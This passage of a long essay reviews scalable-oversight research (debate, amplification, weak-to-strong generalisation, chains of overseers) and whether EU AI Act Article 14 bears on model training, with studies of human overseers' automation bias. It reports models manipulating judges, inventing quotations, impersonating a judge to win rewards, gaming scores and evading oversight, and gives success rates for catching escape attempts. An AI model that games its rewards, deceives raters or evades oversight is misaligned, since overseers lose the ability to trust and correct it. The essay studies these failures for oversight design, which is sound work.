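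The fourth step looks likely to cause the problem that Wen and colleagues found, but a debater with a false claim has to defend it against an equally capable opponent, who can direct the judge to its weakest point. The hope, as described in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), is that honesty is the best strategy at every equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone.

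Debate could also save the judge a lot of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures that work as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and proves that this number can be small even for complex problems. However, the proof concerns mathematical functions, and ordinary arguments about a loan are much less precise.

### Building up from easier tasks

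Recursive reward modelling trains the raters' assistants as well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a structure in which models that predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which then become more capable. For financial analysis, a developer might first train an assistant to list every debt in a bank statement, because people can check such a list in minutes. With that assistant's help, raters could judge summaries of an applicant's finances, and their ratings could train a better assistant to help them judge the full analysis.

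*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as building a training signal for a hard question from the answers to easier ones. A person might split "Can this applicant repay the loan?" into questions about income, debts and spending, put each to a copy of the model, and combine the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, copies of the improved model answer the parts of a harder question.

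Both methods need tasks that people can divide into parts or approach in stages. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that scalable oversight usually depends on this kind of special structure. The question of whether an analysis omits a debt is easy to separate from the rest, but the question of whether it is misleading overall may not be, because an analysis can mislead even if every page is accurate. A mistake by an early assistant can also affect all the ratings that people later give with its help.

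### Testing a method with non-experts

These methods are hard to test because they are meant for tasks that people cannot judge. If no one knows whether a financial analysis is right, no one knows whether the judge of a debate about it picked the right side. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the method to get correct answers out of the model without help from experts. Experts then grade the answers.

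Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Their participants answered specialised exam questions, and questions about a story of some 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to consult. The method was just to chat with an unreliable AI assistant. All questions were multiple choice with four options, and the table shows the share of correct answers:

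| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, which was encouraging at the time. Participants learned to ask for quotations they could look up, and to rephrase the same question several times to see if the model contradicted itself.

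But the experiment was small, with five participants per task, and Bowman and colleagues left out one from each group who did too well without help. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, so people could learn when to trust the model. Raters don't get that feedback on truly hard tasks. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. The group's combined answers to exam questions were right 81% of the time when they carried the highest confidence level, 99%.

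### Does debate help the judge?

Early results for debate were strong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. The judge chose between two answers, and a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Compared with judging without help, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

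Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The model argued for the wrong answer half the time. AI judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person who reviews one model's answer in practice is in a similar position. Judges became less accurate when the single model was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Debate needs the second result to hold if training is going to reward persuasion.

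The debaters in this experiment had read the story and the judge hadn't, so some of the benefit may have come simply from the quotations. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with a judge who answered the question alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks the advantage was small or absent. The raters in the loan example have the whole file but lack time and accounting skill, so the weaker result applies to them.

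Elasky and colleagues may have found part of the explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

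Debate helped in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without verifying them. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

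The newest results with people are more modest than those of 2024. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and 57.6% is still a weak basis for a reward. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%.

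The results were mixed for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop may be due to chance.

Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found that it was for questions about a story, where quotations could settle disputes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in one-to-one conversations, AI models argued equally persuasively for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. The truth had an advantage only when people were already confident of it. These conversations had no opponent to expose a bad argument, so the result doesn't show that debate fails, but raters on hard tasks will usually be unsure too.

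An opposing debater does not always keep judges from being fooled, either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a cognitive bias, and 121 of 196 judges sided with that debater. Judges who referred to a bias in their comments were fooled about as often as the others. Those who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories did better, but there were only eight of them.

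### Debate as a training method

The experiments so far measured how well a judge does with models that have finished training. To supply a training signal, debate must also work when a model has thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their 2026 experiment, using mathematics problems whose answers they knew but did not use as rewards.

A single model solved a problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". The weaker judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice's answer, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, a second model trained without a critic, and a third received rewards based on the known answers.

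At its best, the model with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the known answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap, or only about two percentage points. More usefully, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training continued. Without a critic it declined, and a developer who didn't know the right answers would not have known when to stop training.

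Debate needed a lot of adjustment to work. In preliminary tests Bob, the critic, won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. They think that without such restrictions, training by debate would normally teach the critic to manipulate the judge. With an even weaker judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply in a further round largely compensated for that judge's weakness.

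Their paper also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to easier problems and less capable models. Both experiments used mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong. It is unknown whether debate would work as well for judging a loan applicant's prospects, and developers most need a better signal for that kind of work.

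### Arguments with a flaw that no one can find

Debate can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with a thousand steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find it. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but has to choose a step to challenge, and almost any step will be correct. The dishonest side then wins. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

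*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from number theory. A computer can quickly establish that a number with thousands of digits is not prime, but finding its factors may take impossibly long. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, just one of these assertions may be false. The opponent knows that one is false but has no practical way to find out which.

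The remedy in the same paper is to have the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of picking out the false one. Giving each of a thousand steps a 99.9% chance of being true amounts to expecting one error somewhere, so the opponent can express justified doubt without knowing where the flaw is. A mathematical proof supports this method under stated assumptions, but the method would still have to work with real models and with arguments that don't divide neatly into steps.

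Obfuscated arguments are one obstacle to using debate as evidence that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which contributed to the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, outlines such an argument for a model trained through debate to be honest. The argument would require a judge who usually picks the right side, but Elasky and colleagues list further assumptions: that training settles into a stable result, that the model tries out enough different behaviour during training, and that obfuscated arguments are under control. The sketch concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

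### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The methods above aim to improve the ratings. Weak-to-strong generalisation instead uses ratings that contain mistakes to try to train a model that does better than its raters. This could work because a large model may already have learned how to do a task in its earlier training, so the ratings only have to indicate which task people want done. For example, a model trained on thousands of accounting textbooks may recognise a sound analysis even if its raters sometimes misjudge analyses.

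Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human raters:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could possibly do. This is the ceiling.

Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the share of the distance between the small model and the ceiling that the larger model covers:

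performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the small model correctly classifies 60% of financial analyses as sound or unsound. The larger model reaches 72% after learning from the small model's labels, and 80% after learning from correct ones. The performance gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that the errors in the small model's labels did not reduce the larger model's accuracy. The research group EleutherAI explains that a larger model that copied the small one perfectly, including its mistakes, would get 0. Calculating the measure requires correct answers, so developers cannot use it on the tasks where they most want to know it.

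The larger model did better than its supervisor in almost every setting, though the margin varied by task. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the student typically recovered about 25% of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to also reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. For chess puzzles, going through models of intermediate size helped.

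The larger model recovered much less of the gap, usually about 10%, on the task closest to real training, which was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

They also explain why their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. Large models have read a lot of human writing, so a future model may imitate a human rater's mistakes more easily than these models imitated a small model's. The models' training text also included examples of people performing similar tasks well, and such examples may not exist for tasks beyond human ability. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) identifies a related danger, that the stronger model may be confidently wrong on exactly the examples where its supervisor has a blind spot.

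In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for better training methods, using two small models and a set of human preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% of it within five days, for about $18,000.

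This result falls short of a solution. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training software, it improved the score by half a point, no more than random variation. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. The agents also looked for ways to get a high score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could do without the weak supervisor.

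### Chains of overseers

Many proposals assume that people will supervise the most capable models indirectly, by supervising a somewhat weaker model that supervises a stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini", and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

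The games were a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden malicious code, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. For an overseen model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

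The rates fall further for stronger models. Debate did best partly because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters did not get much better at deceiving them.

Adding steps to the chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, the first Guard and the final Houdini might be evenly matched in a game despite the 400-point difference, with each point of general ability worth one point in the game. Under Engels and colleagues' formula, a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Adding one intermediate model creates two steps, each with a 76% chance of success, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each has an 85% chance, but the whole chain succeeds only 52% of the time.

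These figures come from language models playing games in artificial settings, so they are not forecasts for real systems. A simulated escape is very different from a real one. The debate game also depended on the two debaters opposing each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Still, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that developers can make oversight reliable just by adding more layers.

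### Use in current models

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* stated in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. Companies do not publish everything about their training, so some may use them without saying so. Published work from Google DeepMind and Anthropic shows that both are interested, but the debate experiment was research on mathematics problems, and the one reported attempt to apply a new weak-to-strong method to production training brought no measurable gain.

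Developers are known to use a simpler method, in which AI models rate answers. Elasky and colleagues write that training on work that is hard to check relies substantially on expert labels, AI ratings or both. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used an AI rater without a critic to help it as their baseline, and their model learned to get high rewards from it by impersonating the judge.

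## Does Article 14 require anything about how a model is trained?

Article 14 probably doesn't directly require anything about how a model is trained. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system in use, and the provider can choose how to achieve that. But there is a serious argument that the article applies to training indirectly, because training affects how easily people can spot a system's mistakes.

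The two kinds of oversight compare as follows:

| | Human oversight under Article 14 | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| When does it happen? | While the system is in use | Mainly during training |
| Who does it? | People the deployer assigns, such as recruiters | The developer's raters, often with help from AI models |
| What do they oversee? | A high-risk AI system and its outputs in a particular setting | A model's answers, usually before anyone builds it into a product |
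| What power do they have? | They can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Their ratings change the model's parameters |
| What counts as success? | Less risk to health, safety and fundamental rights | A training signal that rewards good answers even when raters could not judge them unaided |
| Might the system be working against them? | The article covers malfunctions and over-reliance, but does not mention deception | Yes, because a model can learn to mislead its raters if this earns rewards |

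Shared vocabulary makes some of these differences easy to miss. Baum and Laux point out that "human-in-the-loop" can describe both a person who labels training examples and a manager who can override a hiring recommendation.

Human oversight can also feed into training. If recruiters find in a weekly audit that a CV tool keeps misjudging foreign certificates, the provider may retrain the model on corrected examples.

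### The argument that Article 14 covers training

The argument that Article 14 covers training starts from its first paragraph, which requires high-risk systems to be "designed and developed" so that people can effectively oversee them. For a system based on a language model, much of the development is training. Article 10, in the same part of the Act, uses the same verb when it requires systems that involve training a model to be "developed on the basis of" data sets that meet certain quality criteria. It would be odd if "developed" included training in Article 10 but not in Article 14.

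The word "effectively" adds to this. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight depends on knowledge, and training on human approval can make a model's mistakes harder to spot, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the model in a CV tool has learned in a similar way to give convincing reasons for its rankings. The recruiter can't tell which rankings to override, because the mistaken rejections look as well founded as the correct ones. It is hard to call this effective oversight, even though the recruiter can override any ranking.

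Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's level of autonomy. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software to do so. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways training could lead an agent to evade oversight. The model may have learned from text containing many examples of people, organisations or AI systems evading it. Or reinforcement learning may have rewarded evasion, perhaps only because it helped the model reach some other goal. In both cases, the agent might evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid it.

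But to remedy this, Nannini and colleagues recommend constraints outside the model, such as asking a person to confirm high-impact actions, making actions reversible where possible, and letting the deployer adjust what the agent may do alone. Their analysis therefore supports the premise that training matters for human oversight, but it does not show that Article 14 regulates training.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, come closer to that conclusion. They think people cannot oversee agents well enough just by reacting to what they do. Checking every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm too late. People should therefore also decide in advance which rules and values the agent should follow and when it should hand over to a human, and revise these decisions after examining what it did.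 They argue that if effective oversight depends on this, Article 14 obliges providers to design agents that make it possible.

A provider might need to train the model to follow such rules, but Baum and colleagues treat aligning the model as only one of three kinds of mechanism. The others are containment built into the agent, such as a separate module that blocks forbidden actions, and external safeguards, such as a tripwire that calls in a human. They leave open which kind or combination will work best. If no available mechanism is good enough for a high-risk agent, they think companies should postpone deploying it.

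### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 add

The argument is stronger if it also relies on three other articles that apply to high-risk systems and concern training more directly than Article 14 does.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the whole life of the product. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test systems before sale and, as appropriate, at any time during development. They must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool might decide in advance that recruiters should catch at least 80% of wrongful rejections in a sample. If recruiters catch 30%, and training the model differently could feasibly improve that, the provider's duty under Article 9 to reduce risks through design and development is a better basis for demanding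 the change than Article 14.

Recital 65 suggests that the Act does not require particular training. It states that measures against foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system, although it encourages providers to consider such training. This passage covers only misuse, so one could argue that the Act may require additional training to address risks in normal use. But it isn't always clear whether a problem arises from misuse or normal use. A recruiter who accepts convincing but wrong rankings may be using the tool as intended, but if the instructions tell recruiters to check the original CVs and the recruiter doesn't, the provider can call it foreseeable misuse.

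Article 10 comes closest to regulating the training signal. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires suitable practices for managing training data, including how people annotate and label it. *Recital 67*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the quality requirements extend to labels. Data sets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" in view of the system's purpose.

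Providers must also address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A company that treats human raters' approval of an answer as a measure of its correctness is making such an assumption, which may be wrong on difficult tasks.

Even so, Article 10 does not prescribe a method for producing good labels. A provider could hire experts, throw out doubtful ratings or give raters an AI critic. It is also unclear how far the article covers rewards that a reward model or AI judge generates during training, since these may never form part of a data set in the ordinary sense. The article more clearly covers the human choices used to train a reward model, which are plainly labelled data.

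Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Two of its rules concern training specifically:

- If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A CV tool could create such a feedback loop by learning from hiring decisions that its own rankings had influenced.
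- Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against attackers who manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training.

The rule on attackers doesn't cover mistakes by honest raters. Those mistakes matter under Article 15 if they make the system less accurate or robust, but the provider can respond in any way that brings the system up to the required level.

The European Commission's research centre similarly concluded that, under the cybersecurity requirement in the 2021 proposal, a system could comply despite weaknesses in its model if measures elsewhere dealt with the risks effectively (JRC, 2023). It added that this would not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems based on emerging technologies might be unable to comply at all. The same reasoning applies to human oversight, where a provider can often, but not always, make up for a model's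 weaknesses in the rest of the system.

### The argument that it does not

Article 14(1), in the text published by the European Commission, is about overseeing systems "during the period in which they are in use". The only means it mentions is "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The five abilities in Article 14(4) are also for the people who oversee the finished system. A provider can give recruiters a button that stops rejection emails without knowing anything about the raters who helped train the model.

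Article 14(3) makes it even harder to find a duty to train models in a particular way. Because it lets providers leave oversight measures to the deployer, some hiring systems, for example, could meet the requirement mainly through a second recruiter who reads a sample of rejected applications. The provider would still have to design the system so that these measures work, but this might only require giving the recruiter access to the applications and a way to restore them.

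Article 14 particularly addresses risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which include the rules on data and accuracy. An unwritten rule in Article 14 about training data or rewards would duplicate those rules without their detail.

Spain's AI supervisory authority, AESIA, divides the subject in much the same way. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which isn't legally binding, recommends an interface, a governance model with staff training, and arrangements for people to intervene. It also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much. The guideline refers providers to AESIA's guides on Articles 9 to 13 and 15 for the design and development measures that Article 14(1) calls for.

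Some scholars' definitions also separate oversight from training. Sterz and colleagues exclude engineering decisions from oversight, and Baum and Laux count a choice as design, rather than human involvement in the system's operation, if nobody can revisit it during the system's life. These definitions are limited evidence about what Article 14 requires, because it is itself a rule about design. Even if training a model is not oversight, a provider might have to train it in a way that makes oversight possible.

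### When another company trained the model

Another difficulty is that Article 14 binds the provider of the high-risk system, who often did not train the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that provide models from those that fine-tune them, those that integrate them into products, and those that deploy the products. The maker of a CV tool may be only an integrator, which pays for access to a model, writes instructions for it and builds the screens that recruiters use. Such a company did not choose the raters and cannot change their ratings.

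This doesn't excuse the maker if recruiters can't oversee its product. The Act is meant to ensure that the maker gets enough help from its suppliers. Under the amended Article 25(4), as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component must have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of things supplied. Companies that publish components other than general-purpose AI models under a free and open-source licence are exempt.

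Article 25(2) applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to screen CVs. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing, where relevant. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The maker of the CV tool can use Article 25(4) to ask what kinds of mistakes the model tends to make, how its developer tested it, and whether raters had difficulty judging its answers. It has no express right to have the model retrained. If retraining were the only way to comply, the maker might argue that it counts as "other assistance". But the two companies must agree in writing on what assistance is given, and a small software company has little influence over a leading AI developer. The AI Office, the Commission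 body responsible for general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary contract terms. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's roles suggest. For example, the maker may buy the model through an intermediary that knows little about how it was trained.

The maker can still choose another model, change what recruiters see, limit the tool to simpler tasks or decide not to sell it. If the supplier allows it, the maker can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the maker's own examples. Article 10 would then apply to those examples. If the maker only writes instructions for the model, it might claim that it does not use training techniques. If that is right, Article 10(6) would apply the data rules only to its testing data. An authority could reply that the system still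 depends on a trained model, whoever trained it.

If the model is general-purpose, the company that trained it has its own duties under a separate chapter of the Act.

### Which reading is better?

The text of Article 14 is better read as requiring a result than as prescribing how to train a model. The phrase "designed and developed" is broad enough to include training, so a provider cannot dismiss training as irrelevant. But Article 15 uses the same phrase about accuracy, and in both articles the phrase introduces a property the system must have. Neither article prescribes a method of supervising the model during training.

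The CV-screening tool could meet Article 14's requirements for human oversight even if its model was trained without scalable oversight. In one version of the tool, the model's developer used only ordinary human ratings to train it. Before selling the tool, the provider tests it with recruiters and finds that they accept most of its wrongful rejections because its written explanations sound convincing. The provider doesn't retrain the model, but replaces the explanations with a display of each job requirement next to the relevant lines of the CV. Recruiters then catch most of the mistakes, and they can also restore any applicant and pause the rejection emails.

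In the other version, the developer trained the model through debate, and it worked so well that only 1% of the tool's rejections are wrong. The tool sends the emails immediately, and recruiters see only the shortlist. With 2,700 rejections, 27 people lose their chance unfairly, and a recruiter who hears about one of them can neither reverse the decision nor stop the tool. The tool therefore fails Article 14, even though its model is accurate. The training may help the provider satisfy Article 15, but it does not replace the ability to override an output.

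A harder case would be a tool whose mistakes remain convincing however the provider changes the interface. If the provider trained the model itself, an authority could argue that the provider has not "developed" the system for effective oversight. The provider might solve the problem with independent checks or a narrower purpose. If that fails, it may have to retrain the model or give up selling the tool for this use. Article 14 would then affect training in practice, though the provider could still choose the method.

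No court has decided such a case, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Courts may have to decide how many mistakes an overseer must be able to catch, and whether an authority can insist on a particular change in training when other solutions exist. The state of the art would probably matter, because Recital 65 makes it a guide to choosing risk management measures. At present this would favour a provider who has not used debate or a similar method, because the evidence for training with these methods is still limited.

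## How well can people oversee AI outputs, and may AI help them?

Article 14 requires effective oversight, but in experiments, people who check AI output often accept its mistakes, and they also reject correct output. How well they do depends on their skill, their working conditions and how good the system is. The Act does not prohibit AI tools that help overseers, but a person must still be able to judge the output and intervene.

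### What people do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. There was no such product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

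| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong, so expertise alone is weak protection against automation bias. These error rates don't predict those in hospitals, because the product was fictitious and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

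*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below normal when they received wrong AI advice. It adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Overseers are therefore likely to rely on a system most when they are least able to check it. Raters also have the most trouble with these cases during training.

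Other evidence is more encouraging. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. In the researchers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. That counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

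### A test with recruiters and bankers

The experiment closest to the Act's own concerns comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied hiring and lending in three stages:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for repaying a loan.
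2. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results from age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.
3. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

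The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The researchers had warned this group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias. Overseers can apparently trust a system too little overall and still adopt its prejudices, because their overrides don't target the prejudiced recommendations.

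Adding up numbers is very different from doing a job, and the professionals got no feedback on their choices. But the follow-up interviews suggest that some of the difficulty would also exist in a real company. Participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

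### Does adding a person improve the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments for the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the comparison group) / standard deviation

A positive value means that people with AI did better than the comparison group. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, with a mostly new set of studies:

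| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI usually helps people, but the two together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The second figure for 2026 is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers.

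The 2024 analysis found that the benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

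A 2024 trial with 50 physicians fits this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Human oversight could still be useful despite these averages. Article 14 aims to prevent harm, and an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may be worth having if she stops the few worst mistakes. Also, in most of the experiments, the person made every final decision with the AI's advice, rather than monitoring a system and stepping in occasionally. But the results undermine the assumption that giving a person the last word improves a decision, and that assumption becomes weaker as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

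It is also unclear how much explanations help. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the researchers warn that such associations don't establish a cause. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A provider who adds an explanation to every score therefore can't assume that recruiters will catch more mistakes.

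### Rules that legitimise flawed systems

Some critics think that oversight requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed policies from around the world and found that they rely on people to protect the public from algorithmic errors and biases, although most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. He argues that the requirements create a false sense of security. Agencies adopt algorithms that they might otherwise have had to reject, and vendors and policymakers face less accountability for the harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on that oversight.

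In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does or whether that has any effect.

Green's argument applies less strongly to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on human review alone, because providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. They cannot avoid these requirements by adding a reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

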